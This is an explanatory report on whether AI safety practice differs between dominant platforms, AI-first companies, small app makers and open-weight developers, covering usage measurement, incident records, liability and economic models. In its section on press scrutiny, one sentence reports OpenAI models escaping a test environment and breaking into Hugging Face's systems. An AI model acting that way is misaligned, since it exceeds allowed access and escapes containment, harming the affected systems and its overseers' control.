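# AI delivered by dominant platforms or by startups: what it changes in safety practice

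## What the question compares and how AI products reach users

People use advanced AI from several kinds of company. Some, such as Google and Microsoft, dominated a digital market before they added AI to their products. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, began as AI startups and are now very large. Many small firms sell products that run on a model they pay another company to use, and some developers publish models for anyone to download. Safety practice is what these companies do to prevent harm, detect it and correct it. It matters to lawmakers whether safety practice differs between these kinds of company, because some AI laws already apply only to the largest developers.

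A language model might give the wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller. Google could show that answer in an AI Overview, a summary that its Gemini models write at or near the top of search results (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). In June 2026, Google said AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users (EconoTimes, *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*). A ten-person company could show the same answer in a health app with 20,000 users. If one user in a million sees the error each month, that is about 2,500 people a month on Google and one person roughly every four years in the app.

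A group of 2,500 people may well include a pharmacist or a journalist who takes a screenshot of the answer. Google runs both the model and the search page, so it can remove the answer without asking anyone. The small company can pull its app, but it cannot retrain the model it rents, and it may have no money to pay damages to a user who is harmed.

### Four channels

An incumbent platform is a firm that dominated a digital market before generative AI and now adds AI to its existing products. Google, with its AI Overviews, is the clearest current case. AI Overviews are an embedded AI feature, meaning AI inside a product people already use, because people who come to search also get an AI answer. Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026), thinks Google wins in AI if it convinces people that they don't need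 to go elsewhere for such answers.

An AI-first company, by contrast, exists to build AI models. OpenAI is an example, and people mostly reach its chatbot, ChatGPT, by choosing to open it. A small entrant is a young or small firm that sells an AI product, usually built on a model rented from a larger company. The toy maker FoloToy, for example, has sold a talking teddy bear that ran on an OpenAI model. The remaining channel is the open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its models this way and cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

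The division between incumbents and startups is too coarse for this market. OpenAI began as a startup, but by July 2026 it reported over a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of 962 cases in the press-based AI Incident Database, already lists OpenAI among 16 "Big Tech" companies, alongside Google and Microsoft. Classifying OpenAI as a startup instead would produce quite different totals from the same records.

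The small firms also depend on the large ones. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace which companies supply others with models, chips, computing, data and money. The best-connected 10% of companies held about 80% of the relationships between companies, and concentration has broadly risen since the end of 2023 even as more companies joined. Some of the measured concentration comes from the method. The searches started from 36 model makers and ran in English, so big model makers were bound to look central. But the count treats every relationship alike, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting firms by revenue would show more concentration.

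Incumbents and AI-first companies also have close business ties. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and sells products that run on its models. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. An incumbent can also be mainly a customer for other firms' models. When Cen and colleagues ranked organisations by how far upstream they sit in the supply of models, Apple came out near the bottom, close to the US military. A firm's age and size therefore don't determine whether it controls the model behind its product, which matters a good deal for safety.

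### From model maker to user

A foundation model, or general-purpose model, is software that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text, images or sound and can perform many different tasks. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first collect and clean the data. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a ten-person company rents access to an existing model.

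An AI product combines one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, adds a chat window, web access and other features to models such as GPT-5. Such products often include filters that block harmful requests or replies. A company that rents a model builds its own surrounding software, which sends the user's text to the model and receives the reply through an application programming interface (API), a connection between two computer programs. The model's weights stay on the servers of the model maker or a hosting company.

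Google rents out models on a large scale. Its API traffic reached nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute by October 2026, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Google is therefore both an incumbent platform for people who use its search engine and a supplier to startups that rent its models. Intermediaries such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Hugging Face also make models available, and *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that one actor can fill several of these roles.

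Control over the final answer divides roughly as follows.

| Who | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The weights, its own standing instructions and filters; it can retire the model or cut off a customer | What a customer builds around the model; copies of weights it has published |
| Hosting company | Which models it offers, and to whom | The training of other firms' models |
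| Company selling the app | Its own instructions, filters, age checks and choice of model; it can close the app | The maker's original weights and standing instructions |
| User | Their own messages, and any settings on offer | The instructions that others have placed above theirs |
| Anyone running an open-weight model | Weights, instructions and filters on their own copy | Other people's copies |

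The instructions in this table are mostly system prompts, standing text that the model reads before the user's message. Model makers write some and app companies add their own. The maker's instructions take precedence over the app company's, and both take precedence over the user's. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that each party generally sees only the text it wrote itself. To test whether placement matters, they gave six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. All six models produced more biased descriptions of people when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap grew with model size. A user who receives such a description cannot trace it to a line the app company wrote.

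App companies also have limited knowledge of the models they rent. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), they cannot probe a rented model as they would one built in-house. If they must explain a decision to a customer, they have to build on whatever explanation their supplier provides.

### Provider and deployer

In plain usage, the provider makes an AI system or model, and the deployer puts it to use for customers or staff. One firm can be both, as Google is with AI Overviews.

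The EU's AI Act makes this distinction differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. The ten-person company with its health app is therefore a provider, even though it never trained a model. It is also a "downstream provider", the Act's term for anyone who integrates a model into a system. The company that trained the model is the provider of the model, and *General-purpose AI models*, a note by the law firm CMS, confirms that obligations can apply at both levels. A hospital that uses the app with its patients would be a deployer.

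The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, still contains these definitions. But the AI Incident Database uses "deployer" for whoever is responsible for the system in the real world, which would include the app company. The same firm can therefore be called a provider in a legal text and a deployer in the incident record.

### Four outcomes, and what counts as evidence

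Incident visibility is how likely an incident is to become known to users, researchers, regulators or the public. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property or the environment. The OECD calls it a hazard if the harm could plausibly follow but has not.

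Counting incidents looks like the natural test, and it is a poor one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things, which one can write as a product:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that anyone records

Suppose a large firm's product has a billion uses and causes one harm per million uses, while a small firm's has a million uses and causes ten per million. If a database records one harm in a hundred, it will list about ten incidents for the large firm and probably none for the small one, although the small firm's product is ten times as dangerous per use.

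The recorded share also varies between firms. Incident databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, a limitation that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) reports in its own data. Company disclosures have a different bias. Firms that invest more in detection find more violations, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), so a careful firm can look worse than a careless one. Legal reporting duties do not fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues find them narrow, and neither the EU's nor California's requires regulators to publish the reports. Better evidence comes from comparing pairs of firms that had the same kind of failure, including when each fault began, who noticed it, and when anyone outside the company found out.

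Liability determines who must legally answer for the harm and, in practice, who pays. Judgments, settlements and statutes are good evidence of who is liable; a lawsuit shows only that someone has made a claim. The chain of suppliers makes liability hard to assign. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that a risk may arise from the way two firms' components interact, so that neither firm created it alone or could have warned the customer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would assign liability for each layer to whoever controls it. It also points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to makers of defective software and components. Even a successful claim may recover little from a judgment-proof firm, one with too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause.

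Speed of rollback is the time a company takes to withdraw or reverse a release, a feature or a model update after it has reached users. A timeline of the release, first complaint, first restriction and full withdrawal, with a note of whether the fault came back, is more useful evidence than a written plan. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a scale from teams with no system for turning off or rolling back a harmful model to teams with a comprehensive one, but a high grade shows that a team is prepared for a rollback, not how well it carries one out. The maker of an open-weight model can do little to withdraw it beyond taking down its own download page.

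Concentration of oversight describes how many organisations, and which ones, are responsible for checking and correcting AI products. Evidence includes legal duties, suppliers' terms of use, and cases in which a supplier cut off a customer. In the supply map based on data from Cen and colleagues, 852 organisations lie within two supply steps of OpenAI and 1,019 within two of Google. A supply link does not prove that the supplier supervises anything, but it does mean that a supplier's rule or mistake can reach many products at once.

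### Two opposing expectations

AI might be expected to be safer in the hands of large firms, which have more money and reputation to lose and can afford staff to test products and answer complaints. A firm that owns the whole chain can also turn a feature off for everyone with one decision. A small entrant has few of these advantages. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how the AI supply chain lets such firms use technology they could never afford to build, but leaves them knowing less than their suppliers do. In the AI Incident Database, Richards and colleagues found no responses from the companies or anyone else in the typical cases where a third party had deployed a large firm's language model. Press scrutiny is another reason to expect large firms to be safer. Cen and colleagues collected 35 documents from 18 publishers on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI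 models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A ten-person company would be unlikely to get that much scrutiny.

The opposite expectation also rests on the platforms' size. A faulty update at a dominant platform reaches hundreds of millions of people before anyone has studied it, and many of them never chose to use AI. The firm can correct the fault on its own servers without telling anyone. It is also harder to discipline, because it has the lawyers and money to outlast a claimant and customers who depend on its models cannot easily leave. The incident record offers some support here too, though the evidence is thin. Richards and colleagues found that one company was both developer and deployer in almost 45% of all incidents but in only 33% of those with a tagged response, so accountability did not reliably increase when a single company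 was identifiably responsible. However, only 48 incidents had any tagged response, and about 97% of the reports carrying that tag did not meet the database's own definition of an official reply.

Formal models of incentives give reasons for both views, and both may be right about different outcomes, since a firm can be quick to withdraw a feature and slow to admit why. The two views conflict most directly when a firm fixes a problem without disclosing it. If Google corrects the painkiller answer within the hour and publishes nothing, fewer people take the wrong dose, but the ten-person company never learns of the mistake, which its rented model may also make.

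## How much AI use runs through dominant firms

The ten-person company's health app may answer questions using a model that OpenAI trained, running on Nvidia chips in a Microsoft data centre. The share of AI use that runs through dominant firms therefore depends on which part of this chain one measures. It also depends on whether one counts people, time or questions, and the available figures mix all three.

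### Chips and cloud computing

Most advanced AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Few companies own enough GPUs to run a large model, so most rent them from cloud providers, which sell the use of their data centres over the internet. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market and three providers had 74% of the global cloud market, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. These figures are three years old and measure AI use only indirectly. The cloud figure, for example, covers every kind of computing.

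Later spending suggests that the concentration has lasted. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% in the quarter to September 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled, to $30.7 billion (Kanchwala, *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*).

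AI-first companies are among the biggest customers. *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (dasTECHNO, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone paid Microsoft $10 billion in that quarter, which would be about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. The figure needs confirmation because dasTECHNO, a German news site, uses AI to help produce its articles.

A firm with a large share of the chip market has little say over safety in the finished product. Nvidia sells the hardware and has no part in what a chatbot tells a user. A cloud provider has somewhat more power, because it can refuse to host a model or serve a customer.

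### Models

The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active models that read and write text rose from 22 to 453, and the OECD's quality-adjusted price index for such models fell by nearly 80%.

The OECD identifies the leading AI models by comparing each model's price with its performance on standard tests. The models with the best performance available at a given price form what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier. A model stays on the frontier for only a few months before a rival offers better performance for the same price, or the same performance for less. The number of developers with a model on the frontier has risen from two to eight in three years, and the eight include incumbents as well as specialised newcomers from the United States and China.

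These figures describe competition between model makers but are a poor measure of how much people use each model, because a developer with a hundred customers counts as much as Google. The OECD finds market shares hard to obtain, but it still calls the market highly oligopolistic, with a few firms supplying most of it, because entry is so expensive.

Google's own figures show heavy use of its AI but not its share of all AI use. Rijo reports that traffic through Google's API in October 2026 was more than four times that of a year earlier. In July, Google's chief executive said that nearly 500 cloud customers had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year, and that more than 9 million developers were building with Google's models each month (Pichai (2026), *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

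Google also publishes the Gemma family of open-weight models, which people have downloaded more than 900 million times. Downloads are a poor guide to use because one developer may download the same model dozens of times and a single copy can serve thousands of people. Outsiders also cannot count how much a model is used on private machines.

### Standalone assistants

Estimates of chatbot use vary widely. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 46.4% of users in May 2026, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3% (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). The marketing agency Graphite estimated that in September 2026 ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions and each rival had less than 10% (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026).

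Sensor Tower's and Graphite's figures differ mainly because Sensor Tower counts people and Graphite counts sessions. Sensor Tower estimates each assistant's unique users across its website and mobile app, as Huang (2026) explains in *State of AI 2026*, the firm's own summary. Someone who opens an assistant once in a month counts as much as someone who uses it every hour. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports the monthly user counts behind the shares as more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude.

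Graphite adds website visits to app sessions, using data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb. A website visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, and an app session is a period of app use. Someone who opens ChatGPT six times in a day, hours apart, therefore adds six to the total.

The two estimates are roughly consistent if ChatGPT's users open it much more often. Dividing Graphite's 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions by Sensor Tower's 1.1 billion users gives about 56 sessions per user a month. For Gemini, the result is fewer than 12. These figures are rough because they combine two firms' data from different months, but Sensor Tower's figures for time also show heavier use of ChatGPT. Huang puts average monthly use at about 215 minutes for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Among these three assistants, ChatGPT has about 55% of the users and, if those averages hold for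 everyone counted, about 71% of the time.

Two American measures give ChatGPT figures close to Sensor Tower's, although they count different things. The measurement firm Comscore counted the prompts people sent to seven assistants and found that ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Rijo notes that Comscore disclosed neither the size of its panels nor a margin of error. Pew Research Center asked US adults which chatbots they ever use and let them name several (*ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 2026).

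| Source | Date and place | What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hale, from Sensor Tower | May 2026, worldwide | Monthly users | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| EconoTimes, from Graphite | September 2026, worldwide | Sessions on six services | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |
| Rijo, from Comscore | June 2026, US | Prompts on seven assistants | 50% | 30% | Not given |
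| Pew Research Center | February 2026, US | Adults who ever use it | 44% | 24% | 6% |

Graphite's figures have several weaknesses. Its *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, an earlier edition with data to the end of 2025, compared Similarweb's website figures with eight sites' own records and found a close match. It could not check the app figures, and 83% of AI sessions take place in apps. That edition also put worldwide use at 45 billion sessions a month, roughly flat since July 2025, but the newer estimate of 76 billion, up 37% in a year, implies about 55 billion for September 2025. The newer count adds DeepSeek, which may explain part of the difference. Graphite also sells services that help websites get found through search engines and AI, and it acknowledges a financial interest in showing that both are large.

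The choice of measure matters even more for smaller assistants. *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), which uses only mobile-app data, put Claude below 0.5% of the market in December 2025. Five months later, Sensor Tower put its share at 10.3% across apps and the web. Growth alone cannot explain this twentyfold difference, because Sensor Tower's figures show Claude's audience rising about five and a half times in a whole year. Much of Claude's use probably happens outside its mobile app.

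People can also change assistants quickly. In March 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined to work with the Pentagon, US users removed the ChatGPT app at up to three times the usual rate. Huang found that many seemed to switch to Claude, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT for five days. ChatGPT then regained the lead by a narrower margin than before. A company that can lose users over its conduct has a reason to protect its reputation, though this episode concerned a military contract rather than a harmful product.

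Huang attributes Gemini's growth partly to Google's Android phone system and its other services, which put Gemini in front of people who already use them. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* argues more broadly that rivals with their own search engines, office programs and operating systems can reach people in more places than OpenAI can. Google reports more Gemini users than Sensor Tower does, with 950 million a month in July 2026 and over a billion by October.

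### AI inside products people already use

All of the worldwide assistant figures leave out the largest AI feature, Google's AI Overviews. Graphite's total covers only ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek, so it doesn't count reading an AI Overview after a Google search. AI Overviews has 2.5 billion monthly users, more than twice as many as ChatGPT.

Google has added other features of the same kind. Pichai reported in July that AI Mode, which lets people hold a conversation with Google Search, had passed a billion monthly users. In June, more than 140 million people used Ask YouTube, which answers questions about a video. One person may use several of these features, so adding the totals would overstate Google's reach.

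Similarweb found AI Overviews on nearly four in ten US searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Google said in early 2025 that it handled more than 5 trillion searches a year, or over 400 billion a month. If Overviews appeared only half as often worldwide as in the United States, Google would still show more than 80 billion a month. By comparison, Graphite counted 76 billion sessions on six chatbots combined.

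The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot session can contain many questions, while a person may scroll past a summary without reading it. Being shown an AI answer is also different from seeking one, but exposure still matters a good deal for safety. A wrong dose at the top of a search page can mislead someone who never meant to consult an AI system. Choosing another company's chatbot does not remove that exposure. Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google.

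Search and chatbot use are becoming harder to measure separately. Google has combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience. Graphite previously estimated AI use at 56% of the size of search, but left the comparison out of its updated report because it could not make it reliably (Southern, 2026, *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*).

AI use in messaging apps is even less visible. Graphite's count leaves out Meta AI, the assistant Meta builds into its social and messaging apps. In Pew Research Center's survey, 14% of US adults said they had ever used Meta AI, more than twice the figure for Claude. Surveys may also miss some of this use, because people do not always know that a feature in a familiar app is AI.

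Small firms' products are just as hard to count. More than 200,000 apps mention AI in their descriptions, and Huang expected such apps to reach nearly 10 billion downloads in the first half of 2026, with growth in health, finance and education. That total includes large companies' apps, and a mention of AI in an app's description does not show that anyone uses the AI. Still, the total suggests that small entrants' apps add up to a large channel, even though each app is small.

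### Workplace software

Microsoft has an advantage in workplace software much like Google's in search. A company that already pays for Word and Outlook can add Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant inside those programs, without finding a new supplier. It is less clear how many people use it. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) states that Copilot "grew 20 million paid users last quarter", which could mean that it gained 20 million users or reached that total. The number of Copilot customers paying by usage then rose by more than 75% in the quarter to September, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, though that growth rate does not show how many there are.

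Google CEO Sundar Pichai said that nearly 90% of the Fortune 100, the hundred US companies with the highest revenue, use Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI platform for businesses. This figure counts companies rather than people, so a bank where fifty employees are trying the platform counts the same as one where everybody uses it daily. Either bank may also pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

Even with a good count of users, some uses would be hard to assign to a single firm. An employee who asks Copilot to summarise a contract may be using both Microsoft's product and OpenAI's model. Counting that use under only one of them would hide the other's part in any failure.

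### Can newcomers compete with incumbents?

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj make an economic case for expecting incumbents to win. They start from the economist David Teece's work on who profits from an invention. That depends partly on appropriability, or how well a firm can keep control of the knowledge it creates, and partly on complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to turn the invention into a successful product.

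Azoulay and colleagues argue that appropriability is weak in generative AI. Patents, copyright and secrecy are unlikely to keep rivals out for long, because others can learn the methods. If knowledge spreads easily, the profits should go to whoever controls the complementary assets. They name six: computing power, the capacity to run models for users, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, private training data, and the data that users generate as they use a model. More users produce more of this last kind of data, which can improve the model and attract still more users.

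Incumbents can limit newcomers' access to these assets. Azoulay and colleagues therefore expect a highly concentrated market for foundation models, with most startups building applications on top of them, as developers do for a smartphone company's app store. They think the best hope for open models is a "rogue" technology giant that shares its models to weaken its rivals, and they suggest Meta could play this role.

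The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to reconcile with the idea that newcomers would be limited to making applications. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) reports that their combined annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, which implies that it was about $2.5 billion or less at the start of 2024. For comparison, Google Cloud was earning about $123 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

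The theory fits the evidence better if "incumbent" includes the early leaders in AI. OpenAI already had more than 100 million weekly users in late 2023, and Azoulay and colleagues discuss its head start. But Anthropic started well behind OpenAI and has been overtaking it in revenue, and the lead at the frontier the OECD describes passes to a different firm every few months. Early leads in models have not lasted as long as the theory would suggest.

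Complementary assets still matter a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic grew with money from Microsoft and Amazon, and if dasTECHNO's figure is right, OpenAI is paying Microsoft at a rate of $40 billion a year. Since OpenAI's share of the $105 billion was probably less than half, those payments would take up most of its revenue. The newcomers can make models that compete with Google's, but an incumbent may collect much of what their customers pay.

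Distribution is not among the six assets. Gemini's gains through Android suggest that it should be, although Claude has grown fastest of all without its own phone operating system or search engine. Open models have also come from more places than Azoulay and colleagues expected. DeepSeek, for example, is not a technology giant. The OECD finds that open-source development has lowered the cost of entry and put pressure on incumbents' prices.

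### Releasing a model to selected companies first

Safety procedures can also determine who gets a new model first. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview first to selected large companies, under the name Project Glasswing. According to Rijo, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October and likewise restricted it at first to a group of trusted cyber defenders.

The safety argument for such a release is fairly strong when a model is good at finding software flaws. Attackers can exploit the same flaws that defenders would repair, so defenders benefit from seeing them first. Large companies are sensible early recipients because a repair to a widely used operating system or cloud service protects everyone who depends on it. A developer can also vet and monitor a few dozen organisations much more easily than millions of customers.

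But this also gives the largest firms an advantage over their competitors. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and services such as finance. It also says security worries could push customers to buy AI and security products together from one large supplier, making that supplier harder to leave. The ten-person company benefits from repairs to the software it rents, but it cannot use the restricted model to check its own code, which may have similar flaws.

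The OECD describes a risk but does not measure an effect. How serious the risk is depends mostly on how long the restriction lasts. A model usually stays at the frontier for only a few months, so even a short delay could cover most of that time. A few weeks' head start on one model would matter little, but if the same companies got early access to every release, they might always have better tools than their smaller rivals. Developers could reduce the problem by setting an end date for the restriction and admitting small firms whose software many people rely on.

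### Verdict by layer

The claim that AI reaches people mainly through dominant firms is strongest for computing and for AI features people encounter without seeking them out, and weakest for the chatbots they choose to open.

| Layer | Do incumbent platforms and other long-dominant firms lead? | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud | Yes. Nvidia leads in chips and a few large providers in cloud computing | The market shares date from 2023 |
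| Models | They share the lead with AI-first companies, and the best models change often | Counts of developers do not show use |
| Standalone assistants | No. ChatGPT leads on every measure, though Gemini is gaining | Estimates of ChatGPT's share run from under half to over four fifths |
| Embedded features | Yes, and Google has by far the largest measured reach | People may ignore what they are shown, and Meta AI's use is poorly measured |
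| Workplace software | Probably in access to customers; unclear in actual use | Microsoft and Google count different things |

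## What economic theory predicts about safety spending by large and small firms

Both Google and the ten-person company with its health app could pay for more safety testing. Economic models assume that a firm will do so only if the testing saves it more than it costs. The saving depends on how much reputation the firm can lose, whether it could pay for the harm it causes, who else benefits from its spending, and how many products run on the same model.

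### Reputation and new competitors

*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a market in which an incumbent has more to lose from unsafe answers than a new company does. Each company trains a simple statistical model that predicts an output from many inputs. For each set of inputs, the output most useful to the customer often differs from the safest one. The company labels some training examples with the useful output and the rest with the safe one, then fits its model to all of them. A larger share of safe labels makes the model safer but less useful.

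Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that a company suffers reputational damage if its safety violations exceed a threshold. They set a stricter threshold for the incumbent because some regulations impose more requirements on companies that train with large amounts of computing, and because the public is more likely to discover faults in a model that answers more questions. They then calculate how many training examples the entrant needs to match the incumbent's usefulness without damaging its own reputation.

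Their main result is that the entrant can catch up with a limited amount of data even if the incumbent has an unlimited amount. The incumbent's safe labels cost it some usefulness, and more data cannot win that back. Call this loss G. An entrant with no safety constraint can use only useful labels, so it just has to bring its own error below G. The data it needs grows in proportion to

G^(−1/ν)

where ν (nu) measures how fast errors fall as data grows. For language models, Jagadeesan and colleagues take ν to be 0.34, so halving G would multiply the entrant's data requirement by nearly eight. A safety method that costs little usefulness would therefore protect the incumbent from competition as well as its users from harm.

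If the incumbent's data is also limited, the entrant's advantage depends on how much the incumbent has. When the incumbent's dataset is small, the entrant has no advantage and needs about as much data as the incumbent. In a middle range, the entrant's requirement grows more slowly than the incumbent's dataset, so multiplying the incumbent's data by sixteen multiplies the entrant's requirement by only about eight. Beyond that range, more data for the incumbent hardly raises the requirement. An entrant with its own safety constraint can still enter the market if that constraint is looser than the incumbent's, but it needs much more data as the two constraints get closer.

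Scrutiny that falls mainly on dominant firms could make the market more competitive, but a new entrant then wins customers by being less safe. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe this as a race to the bottom.

The model's weakness is that it assumes the difference in safety instead of explaining it. The entrant is less careful because its threshold is looser, and whether real entrants have that freedom is an empirical question. All customers in the model also choose the most useful product, so nobody pays extra for a safe one. The entrant trains its own AI model, as DeepSeek does, while the health app's owner relies on a supplier and inherits much of that supplier's caution.

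### Evidence from restaurant kitchens

Restaurant inspections can show whether a shared brand makes firms more careful. In *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie studied 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors scored each kitchen out of 100, but until 1998 customers almost never saw the score. Low scores carried no fines, and inspectors closed restaurants only in extreme cases, so reputation was the main financial incentive to keep a kitchen clean.

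Chain restaurants had significantly higher hygiene scores than independent ones, as one would expect if a bad meal at one branch puts customers off all the others. In January 1998 the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Average scores rose, and the gap between chains and independents shrank by about half. Independent restaurants also had a reason to clean up once customers could see their grades.

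Franchises, which are branches run by independent owners under the chain's name, give more direct evidence. A franchise owner keeps the money saved by cleaning less, but the whole chain shares the damage to its name. Before the grade cards, franchised Burger King restaurants scored 4.89 points below company-run ones, and afterwards the difference was 0.1 points. Both kinds have the same menu and presumably similar cleaning costs, so the change is hard to explain except by customers being able to see the grades.

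Reputation was still a weak safeguard, since about three quarters of all restaurants fell short of an A grade before the cards. Whether the higher scores prevented illness is also less certain. Jin and Leslie had earlier credited the cards with a 20% fall in hospital stays for food-borne illness, but other researchers questioned how they reached it. Their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), still found a marked fall compared with central and northern California, but no significant fall compared with the rest of Southern California.

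Like a franchise owner, a startup that advertises a famous model inside its product gains from the supplier's name but bears only part of the loss if it damages that name. The comparison has limits, because a supplier can cut off a careless customer, and diners can judge a restaurant more easily than users can judge medical advice. A large firm can protect its reputation either by preventing faults or by keeping quiet about them, and restaurant grade cards worked by making faults harder to hide.

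Market pressure works best when the person harmed is a customer who can leave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes these product accidents from accidents that harm outsiders, such as a writer whose copyrighted text a model reproduces. The writer may never have used the product, so she may have no subscription to cancel. Preventing this kind of harm depends more on liability, and how well liability works depends on whether the company can pay.

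### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses how much care a judgment-proof firm will take. Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would cause harm h, the best level of precaution for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) · h

A firm with assets y cannot pay more than y. If it must pay for any harm it causes and cares only about its average costs, it therefore minimises

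x + p(x) · min(y, h)

When a firm's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, it ignores part of that harm and takes too little care. If its assets are low enough, it may take no care at all.

Suppose, for example, that a precaution costs 1 million and cuts the chance of a 100 million harm from 5% to 1%.

| | Firm that can lose 100 million | Firm with assets of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the precaution | 5 million | 0.25 million |
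| Expected payment with it | 1 million | 0.05 million |
| Saving | 4 million | 0.2 million |
| Cost of the precaution | 1 million | 1 million |
| Worth buying for the firm? | Yes | No |

The precaution prevents 4 million of expected harm in both cases, so society would want both firms to buy it. But buying it pays only for a firm whose assets exceed 25 million, a quarter of the possible damages. Small firms are therefore not always careless in this model, since one with assets just above that threshold would buy the same precaution as one that could cover the damages in full.

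The small firm also has too strong an incentive to launch the product. Without the precaution, it faces an expected payment of 0.25 million for a product that causes 5 million of expected harm. It would launch for a profit of 1 million, even though society as a whole would be worse off.

The table assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. If a court would accept the precaution as sufficient, buying it removes the whole expected payment instead of four fifths of it. The asset level above which the precaution is worth buying then falls from 25 million to 20 million. This is why Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence, though it remains for the firm with 5 million.

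A firm's bank balance may understate what its owners have to lose. Suppose investors value the small company at 200 million because they expect it to grow, and an accident would bankrupt it. The precaution then protects 8 million of expected value and is well worth buying. A promising startup may thus be more careful than the table implies, while a company about to run out of money may be less careful because it has little left to protect.

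Large firms can have the same problem when the possible harm is big enough. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of a hundred million dollars and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Even a firm that can pay takes care only if it expects to have to pay. If one harm in ten led to a successful claim, the precaution would save the large firm in the table only 0.4 million and would no longer be worth its cost. A rich firm can therefore behave as if it were judgment-proof when incidents are hard to see.

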